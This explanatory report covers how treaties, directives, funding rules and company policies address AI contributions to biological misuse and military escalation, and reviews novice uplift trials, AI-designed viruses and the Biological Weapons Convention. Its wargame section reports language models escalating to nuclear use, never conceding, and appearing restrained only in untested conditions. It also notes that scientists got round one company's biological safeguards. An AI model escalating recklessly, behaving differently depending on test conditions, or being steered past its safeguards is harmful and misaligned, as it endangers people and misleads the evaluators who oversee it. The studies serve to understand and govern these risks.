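# Governance instruments for AI-enabled biological misuse and military escalation

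## The two dangers and the kinds of rule that address them

Governments, research funders, armed forces and companies have written a large and uneven body of rules to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from contributing to two dangers, biological misuse and military escalation. Biological misuse is the deliberate use of biology to cause harm, whether by a state, a group or one person. Escalation is a move from crisis to war, or from a lower to a higher level of force, including the use of nuclear weapons. The two have little in common physically. A person who wants to misuse biology needs living material and somewhere to work with it, whereas a war can widen because an officer briefly believed a wrong report.

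Both dangers involve the same technology. A general-purpose AI model answers questions, writes computer code and summarises documents on nearly any subject, so a laboratory and a military headquarters can both use it. A handful of companies make the most capable models, known as frontier models. The rules come from many more sources: a treaty in force since 1975, a White House policy of November 2026, internal orders at defence ministries, and documents that AI companies write for themselves and can change.

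### From a wish to cause harm to the harm itself

*Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides deliberate misuse into planning and physical stages, which together offer many places for a safeguard. In outline, the stages are knowledge, design, material, production and release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes from a review of the field that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical work remains a substantial barrier.

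The most obvious use of general-purpose models is to supply knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the relevant information is already on the internet, but a model lets a novice find it and put it in context faster. Some models can also talk a user through a failed procedure over video or audio. Uplift is the usual term for how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available. A model that recites a textbook to someone who already owns it therefore provides no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

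Developers train biology models on data such as DNA or protein sequences to predict or design biological molecules. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an assessment by a US expert committee, found that these tools help most with generating ideas and designs. The committee also judged that no tool could design a virus from scratch, but researchers have since used biology models to design viruses that infect bacteria. General-purpose models increasingly operate these specialised tools for users, so the distinction between knowledge and design is less clear than it was. A design is still only a computer file that someone has to turn into a physical product and test, and designs often fail.

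Material means organisms, equipment and, in much modern biology, synthetic DNA that companies make to order. AI can advise a buyer but cannot supply them, which is one reason governments have put so many controls at this stage. In synthesis screening, the best known of these controls, a supplier checks who is ordering synthetic DNA or RNA, and what the sequence is, before making or shipping it.

Producing a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and rarely manage to write down. Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge argues in *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* that discussions of AI have often neglected it. Instructions from a chatbot are unlikely to replace this skill. But Sundaram does not treat the barrier as permanent. Laboratories are automating and standardising their work to improve safety and reproducibility,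 and AI-assisted training may teach some of the skill to people who lack it.

In the last stage, release, AI is again likely to contribute to planning. After a release, only public health measures such as disease surveillance, treatments and vaccines can limit the damage. AI can speed up all of these, and the National Academies recommend public investment in it for that purpose.

How much this helps depends heavily on who is using it. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool skills and facilities to do more with the same information. An insider at a legitimate laboratory already has material and training, and may get past checks that would stop a stranger.

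### How AI could widen a war

Writers on escalation usually distinguish three kinds, which Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) set out in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state does not foresee that its action will cross a rival's threshold, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. AI could contribute to any of the three by speeding up decisions, by giving decision-makers wrong or corrupted information, or by leading them to trust it more than they should.

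Armed forces want speed from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, describes AI-enabled systems as speeding up operations. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), commanders in the US war against Iran reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Maven is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information or proposes targets and actions to a human who decides.

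De-escalation takes time. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the Cold War avoided nuclear war because rivals managed a continuously high risk, sometimes barely, with the help of direct channels between them and decisions that took hours rather than seconds, among other things. Short timelines are most dangerous where a state keeps nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes of a warning, as Russia and the United States do. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would slow a launch. In principle, faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (SIPRI, 2025) credits AI with better strategic warning as well as new risks. In a crisis, the benefit would depend on whether commanders used the time saved to think or to act sooner.

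AI systems can produce wrong information because they invent facts, carry over biases from their training data and fail in conditions unlike those they were trained for. An adversary can also tamper with the system or its data. Other wrong information comes from outside the military. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* warns that AI-generated disinformation could degrade the communication rivals depend on in a crisis. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that a system may be good at calculating where a missile will land, since physics determines that, but bad at inferring what an opposing government intends. A false belief about intentions can lead a state to escalate deliberately, because a state that thinks a nuclear attack is imminent may see striking first as its best option. Rules that guard only against accidents would not address this kind of escalation.

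AI could contribute to nuclear escalation even if it is kept out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems states use to warn, direct and restrain their nuclear forces. Conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, aircraft and command links. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a shared satellite could lead the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack, even if the attacker was targeting only conventional operations.

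Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which the operator follows bad advice. Earlier research that they cite found more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. People can also trust automated systems too little, which is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down.

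A rule that a human must decide is not enough on its own. Humans made the decisions on the Vincennes, and a human also made the decision at a Soviet warning post in 1983, when the officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report what proved to be a false nuclear alarm. Chernavskikh and Palayer see the main risk of decision-support systems as the erosion of the conditions for human judgement, more than the removal of the human. Protecting those conditions is much harder to write into a directive than requiring a human decision.

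They also describe how AI could create pressure to use weapons early even if no one makes a mistake. If AI makes conventional weapons and surveillance better at finding mobile missiles or submarines, a state with a small arsenal may fear losing it and feel pushed to use it first. The states with the largest and most varied arsenals are probably safe from this for now.

### The kinds of instrument

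A treaty binds the states that join it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological weapons. As Sundaram explains, the ban depends on purpose, not on any particular technology, so it applies whether or not the maker of a weapon used AI. A SIPRI (2026) report on preventing biological weapons proliferation describes other instruments as reinforcing the convention and putting its main obligations into practice.

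A Security Council resolution can bind every member of the United Nations, including states that have not joined the relevant treaty. Resolution 1540, from 2004, bars all states from helping non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws against it.

Political declarations create no legal duties, and lawyers call them soft law. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which urges endorsing states to train personnel against automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Most United Nations General Assembly resolutions are also soft law. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, on AI in the military domain, led to a report on states' views, according to the UN Secretary-General.

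Within a country, a statute can bind private people and punish them. The law behind the US Federal Select Agent Program penalizes the mishandling of certain dangerous agents and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) stresses that such a law is exceptional, since no single federal law covers biosafety and biosecurity as a whole.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. A company may need one to ship a listed pathogen or certain laboratory equipment. A funding condition is a rule that recipients must follow in return for money. Under the White House policy of 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from certified suppliers.

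Armed forces govern themselves largely by directive, an order from the top of a ministry to everyone below. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let commanders and operators exercise an appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. When a force buys its AI from a company, the contract can add limits. A supplier might sell a model to a defence ministry on the condition that no weapon fires on the model's output alone.

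Finally, a company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and usually only while the company keeps it. Several AI developers have set risk thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will add safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

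### Six questions to put to any instrument

An instrument's legal form is a poor guide to its effect. A treaty without inspectors may change less than a purchasing rule, and a voluntary policy can stop a product launch. The table therefore compares the US condition on buying DNA with the political declaration on military AI on six points: whom each binds, what triggers it, what it then requires, who checks compliance, what the consequences of a breach are, and where it fails. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

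| Question | US condition on buying synthetic DNA | Political declaration on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Recipients of federal life sciences funding; suppliers that want to sell to them | The endorsing states, politically but not legally |
| What triggers it? | Buying synthetic DNA or RNA, or a benchtop synthesis machine | Developing or using military AI |
| What does it require? | Buying only from certified suppliers that verify customers and sequences | Among other measures, training staff to understand a system's limits |
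| Who checks? | NIST develops the standards and tests for suppliers and equipment | Each state checks itself |
| What does a breach cost? | Chiefly the risk of losing the funding | Embarrassment, if anyone finds out |
| Where does it fail? | Buyers who take no federal money | States that never endorsed it, and conduct that nobody outside can see |

The last row is usually the most informative. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, considers the November policy workable for federally funded science and wants Congress to extend screening to everybody else. The policy also places its duties on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models that help with design. That may be sensible, because so much still depends on physical material, but it leaves the earlier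 stages to other instruments.

### Civil regimes, security regimes and dual use

The table's two columns separate civil regimes from security regimes. Civil regimes are rules for companies, researchers and products, enforced by regulators, funders or courts. Security regimes are arms control treaties, military directives and intelligence rules, which states apply to themselves and to each other. Biological misuse falls under both, since the BWC restrains states, and statutes and funding conditions restrain laboratories and firms. Escalation falls almost wholly under security regimes, and some civil AI laws expressly exclude military uses. Export licences and supply contracts have features of both regimes, because civil officials or courts may enforce them for reasons of national security.

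AI models cross this line easily because they are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* applies the term to synthetic DNA, which drives useful innovation but could also be misused to cause harm. Harvard's Belfer Center says AI tools that speed up drug discovery can also reduce the expertise, time and cost of making a biological weapon.

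Anthropic's Claude is an example of how this works with a general-purpose model. It is available to the public, and in November 2024 Anthropic and the defence software maker Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use it too. A biology student might ask Claude why a cell culture keeps dying, and an army staff officer might ask it to condense two hundred field reports into one page. Both requests are ordinary, but the advice that saves the culture could also help someone grow a dangerous organism, and the summary could be used to plan a relief convoy or an air strike. The student is bound by the usage rules of Anthropic, the university and perhaps a funder, while the officer is bound by military orders, the law of war and the terms of the contract.

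A ban on harmful purposes, like the one in the BWC, suits dual-use technology because it does not restrict legitimate study. However, it is difficult to apply at the moment of use, when nobody can see the user's purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that "working scientists" had got round its biological safeguards. The company did not assert that they meant harm. Suppliers, funders and developers therefore screen for things they can observe, such as a customer's identity, a sequence on a list or a model's test score, though each is an imperfect proxy for intent.

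## The evidence on how far AI raises each danger

How much a rule may fairly inconvenience honest users depends partly on how much AI adds to the danger. Researchers have studied this in biology by testing what models know, watching novices work in a laboratory with and without AI, and using biology models to design viruses. For military escalation, they have mostly put language models in charge of fictional countries and recorded what happened.

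### What models know about biology

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialised questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

Low scores on knowledge tests used to offer easy reassurance, because a model that knew less than an expert could hardly stand in for one. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, points out that this reasoning fails now that models beat experts on most such tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many test questions are no longer informative. The recent gains come mainly on difficult tasks, which in theory are more relevant to real risks.

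Planning a whole piece of work is harder than answering questions about it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan routine DNA work from start to finish, and the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. Even with ten attempts at each of 50 planning tasks, it left 14 unsolved. The models made slips that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch, but they rarely lacked basic knowledge. Extra attempts therefore mostly help users who can recognise the right answer, which novices often cannot do.

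Testing a model alone does not show what a person can do with it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials, including a randomised exercise from 2024 in which 15 teams worked with or without a language model, and the model gave no significant uplift. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that access to models from 2025 multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, all on a computer, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that have expert scores.

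AI made no clear difference on one set of problems, where the organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, so some of the uplift on other problems may come from finding the right source quickly. They also report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not mention any difficulty with the models' safeguards, though some of these participants may have had trouble without reporting it.

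None of these participants did any laboratory work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the gap between what such evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Before 2026, the few published laboratory trials had at most about ten participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

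The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause any disease. Staff gave everyone safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. Participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

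The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three. The difference is well within what chance could produce.

The secondary results, however, mildly favor the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people had finished the tasks, they later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks in a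 statistical model. It put the benefit of AI on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

Participants with AI thought less of it as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because people learn a task better by watching someone do it than by reading about it.

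This trial cannot establish that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

Other features of the design could skew the results in either direction. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end, so a novice outside the trial would probably do worse. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and someone more practised with AI might have got more out of it. In a post for METR, someone who helped run the trial says that nobody yet knows whether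 trials like this overstate or understate the real effect. The writer also stresses that the trial addressed only one threat, the lone novice, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

The result surprised the 77 forecasters and experts whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked for predictions beforehand in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the result, and they said they would put it at 0.7% if a later trial found a fivefold uplift.

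### Whether better models would change the result

People disagree about whether AI helped novices so little because its advice was bad or because they lacked hands-on skill. Newer models may help if bad advice was the problem, but better advice won't make up for a lack of skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and chat transcripts from the DNA task, which begins with a planning step that needs no laboratory skill. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with getting that step right. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so practical skill looked like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that just 29 had worked from a plan that could succeed, which raises the success rate among people with a workable plan to 41% and suggests that practical skill was less of an obstacle than it had seemed.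 The 41% probably overstates how well the average participant would do with a workable plan, because people who plan well may also be better at lab work. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, dispute the other explanation. They think the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but diagnosing a failure that no written guide describes takes years of experience. In their view, the need for basic techniques is therefore only a short-lived barrier to misuse. That seems right, but more than nine in ten of Hong's participants did not finish, even with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory.

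Repeating the trial with current models would do more to settle this than further argument. METR proposes a repeat about every six months and notes that four new frontier models came out during the first trial. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning exercise that the developer Reflection ran, but it involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Parry's respondents expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Their earlier forecasts were too high, but these may be too low because they predate the reanalysis of the transcripts.

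### Viruses designed with AI

In September 2025 Samuel King and colleagues released a preprint on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that they had generated with a biology model. *Science* published the work in late summer 2026. CAI's *Researchers have successfully used AI to create brand new viruses* (2026) is typical of how the press announced it.

eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, disputes the words "brand new". The writer, a pseudonymous blogger with some academic background in bacteriophages, compares the model to one that has read a famous poem over and over and then gets its first line as a prompt. What comes out is a variation on something the model already knew. The same writer nevertheless wants this line of research to stop, so doubt about the novelty of the viruses need not go with calm about the risk.

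The experiment shows that a biology model can produce a viral design that works. It is poor evidence about what novices could do, because trained scientists chose the target, made the viruses and tested them. The sceptics' case starts from that physical work. The Congressional Research Service cautions that AI-generated designs may not be viable and so may pose no danger. It also quotes the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna, who said in June 2026, "I'm not seeing chatbots coming up with a brand-new idea." Her remark is about scientific originality, which a person who wants to cause harm may not need.

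Experts may gain more from these tools than novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that skilled users of AI agents can examine far more designs than before. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who have studied some biology at university benefit more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, the best available trial studied the people least able to use the help.

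### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Research on escalation includes no laboratory trials. The early reference point is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), which ran simulations in which language models acted for rival states. All five models escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional US-China crisis to language models and to national security experts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarizes this comparison as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

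*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reuses the design of an earlier wargame and adds two simple, non-technical interventions, which substantially reduced escalation. Some of the aggression in the first studies may therefore have come from the set-up as much as from the models.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate game with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in a rivalry loosely based on the Cold War. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents. Payne ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns. The table shows the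 share of games in which each model reached four levels of nuclear escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, but this is not the rate of nuclear use. Each model played only 12 games against rivals and one against itself, so Gemini's 7% in the last column represents a single game, in which it deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum.

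Two other results are harder to explain away. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one, so it would have seemed fairly restrained to anyone who tested it only without a deadline.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real crises. The game always produced a winner, which may have made concessions look like defeat. The role descriptions portrayed one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, which probably explains some of the bravado. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that their effect therefore can't be fully isolated. No humans played the same game for comparison. Payne considers such simulations useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against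 what they know of human reasoning. A newer paper, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), covers tests of proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

### Advisers rather than commanders

None of these games shows what an officer would do with a model's advice. No state is known to have given a language model command of its nuclear forces. Armed forces use AI to analyse, plan and, as in the 2026 war against Iran, help select targets, and a person can reject the advice. Payne argues that how the models reason still matters because defence ministries are already exploring AI as an aid to crisis decisions, which is a good reason to study them.

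In the biology trials, a model's performance was a poor guide to the performance of the person using it. In Zhang's study, models working alone often outscored novices with access to the same models. In Hong's, models' excellent test scores translated into very little practical success for their users. For the same reason, Payne's rates of nuclear use cannot simply carry over to a headquarters with an AI adviser, where the true rate could be higher or lower.

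In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introductory course could lead officers to rely too much on AI, although the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

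Zhang's novices did better when they deferred more to the models, but their problems had correct answers. In a crisis, nobody can look up what the other government intends, so deferring to a model is much riskier. AI could also affect a crisis by changing what the other side believes. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could seem more credible because humans had less control over them. A government might then see some advantage in handing over control, or in appearing to.

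None of these studies randomly assigns an AI adviser to some crisis decision-makers and compares how far they escalate with how far those without one do. Such an experiment would be the counterpart of the Hong trial, and it would not be especially hard to run with serving officers in an ordinary wargame.

### Which evidence is stronger

The evidence is clearly stronger for biological misuse than for military escalation, mainly because it includes a randomised trial in which people had to do the physical work. It supports the fairly narrow claim that language models of mid-2025 did not make untrained people competent at producing viruses within eight weeks, and that their average benefit on a single task was probably modest. The evidence that AI helps people find and use biological knowledge on a computer is stronger still, and points to a large effect. Regulators can infer little from either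 result about a trained biologist using the models of December 2026, which is arguably the more important case.

The escalation studies are good evidence of how models behave. They show that a model's restraint can disappear when the scenario changes, so a ministry that has tested a model in one kind of crisis should not rely on it in another. They offer very little evidence on whether AI advice makes war more likely, and the case for military safeguards still rests mostly on reasoning about speed and error and on a few historical near misses.

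## The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC binds governments, whereas the laboratory trials studied lone novices. The diplomats who opened it for signature in 1972 were thinking of armies that grew known germs in bulk. More than 180 states have since joined. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that such treaties are not obsolete but are poorly suited to a world where universities, start-ups and contract laboratories hold much of the relevant capability.

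### What the articles require

Under Article I, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article does not list prohibited agents, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a small stock of a dangerous bacterium, but a state would find it hard to justify producing the same bacterium by the tonne.

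Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers agents designed with AI as well as natural ones, though the convention never mentions AI. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) calls this intent-based definition "resilient and future-proof". But outsiders can rarely prove intent, and the convention gives them no procedure for checking.

The ban applies less clearly to AI itself. A government that used a model to design a pathogen for its army would arguably breach the ban on developing weapons before anything physical existed. But a model or a design file is not an agent or a means of delivery, and a state does not breach the convention merely by owning a capable biology model.

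Article III forbids members to transfer banned items to anyone, or to help any state, group of states or international organisation make or acquire them. Lending AI specialists to another government's biological weapons programme would presumably count as help. The article is much harder to apply to publishing an AI biology model for anyone to download, since the publisher has no particular recipient in mind and nearly all users are harmless. The clause on help also doesn't cover helping private groups, a gap that Security Council resolution 1540 addresses.

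The convention applies to companies and individuals only through Article IV, which requires each state to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. Each government chooses its own laws to do this, and no one assesses whether they are adequate.

A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, but any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation, even if that member is the one accused. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, when it alleged that the United States and Ukraine were running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Its proposal for a commission of inquiry failed with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

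Under Article VII, members promise to help a fellow member, but only after the Security Council decides that a violation of the convention has put that member in danger. An outbreak could spread widely while the Council argued about its origin.

Article X gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. For many poorer countries, this is what they get in return for renouncing biological weapons. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each state decides for itself how far its duty to share extends and whether it has complied. Countries that import biotechnology have complained for decades that export controls break this promise. Limits on access to biology models could easily add to this dispute.

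### Checking compliance and investigating attacks

The Soviet Union helped to found the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention gave other members no right to inspect Soviet laboratories, and it still gives members no right to inspect each other's laboratories today.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have a system of confidence-building measures, annual reports in which governments describe their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Many governments do not submit these reports, and no one audits the ones that are submitted. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a test of this system by the non-profit VERTIC and King's College London. The researchers mapped hypothetical routes from acquiring an agent to making a weapon and listed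 what an observer might notice along each route. They compared this list with what states already report and found that the reports did not cover everything on it.

In 1994 the members set up a group to strengthen the convention. It drafted a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits to facilities, but the talks ended in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. The group still exists in law, and newer documents state that they do not replace its mandate. CBW Events (2022), a reporting service that has covered the convention's meetings since 2006, doubts that negotiators would strike the same compromises now. Some of the old working papers are still useful, such as those on how to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one.

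The convention's only permanent staff work in its Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. The unit began with three full-time posts, and members added a fourth for 2023 to 2027. It organises meetings and collects the annual reports, but has no power to investigate anyone.

Alleged attacks fall under separate arrangements. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Article I of the BWC does not explicitly ban use, because the protocol already did. Members agreed in 1996, however, that any use would also violate the convention. The protocol has no inspectors either, but since the late 1980s the UN Secretary-General has had the power to investigate when a UN member reports a chemical or biological attack. Such an investigation does not require a Security Council vote, so no state can veto it.

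The Secretary-General has no standing team and draws on experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance. In 2013 such a mission confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin in Syria. The mechanism has never been tested on a biological attack, which would be harder to establish because investigators might first have to show that an outbreak was deliberate. They also need the host country's consent to enter, and their remit covers only the use of weapons, so it would exclude a state secretly designing them with AI.

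### The chemical weapons comparison

Governments did agree on inspections for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries them out under a treaty that took effect in 1997.

| Feature | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Four | Several hundred |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes, at declared military and industrial sites |
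| Standing scientific advice | Still under negotiation | A board of 25 scientists |
| When members disagree | In practice, one can block a decision | A two-thirds majority can decide |
| After an alleged attack | The UN Secretary-General can send experts | The OPCW can investigate and, since 2018, name the attacker |

The fourth row probably explains more than the others. In 2018 Russia opposed letting the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks, but was outvoted. Under the BWC, where decisions require consensus, Russia's objection would have blocked the proposal.

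Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical weapons, partly for physical reasons. Making a militarily useful quantity of nerve agent takes an industrial plant and particular ingredients, which inspectors can count. Living organisms multiply, so a few vials can quickly become a stockpile in equipment that breweries and vaccine makers also use. Inspectors did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but they produced findings that other governments could act on.

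The OPCW also published a report on AI in March 2026, when BWC members were still negotiating whether to create a body that could write one. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants, but neither they nor BWC officials in Geneva have authority over AI models.

### The Working Group

In December 2022 the convention's five-yearly Review Conference created a Working Group on strengthening the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later said this broke a 21-year deadlock. The group has seven topics: international cooperation, science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help to victims, and the convention's organisation and finances. The conference also asked it to recommend two permanent mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation under Article X. It gave the group 60 working days over four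 years and required it to decide everything by consensus.

CBW Events (2025) reports that delegations had agreed about half of the draft final report by the close of the December 2025 session. Work went much faster in 2026. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had the text colour-coded, with green for passages agreed in formal session and yellow for those agreed informally. By the end of August, green and yellow together made up 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). An automatic United Nations transcript gives a figure of 98.2% when bracketed text, which contains proposals still in dispute, is included.

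These percentages overstate progress in the talks because they count words, and the remaining words are the ones on which delegations disagree most. Even green text is provisional, because a state may withdraw its agreement to any passage if the report as a whole fails. On the first morning of the August session, delegates objected to the first yellow paragraph presented for formal approval, and Meyer asked what the point was of sending people to informal consultations.

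### How the scientific advice would work

Article XII requires reviews of the convention to take account of new science, but Review Conferences meet only about every five years. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes three new bodies to consider new science continuously. Delegates have since revised the draft, but the basic design seems to have survived.

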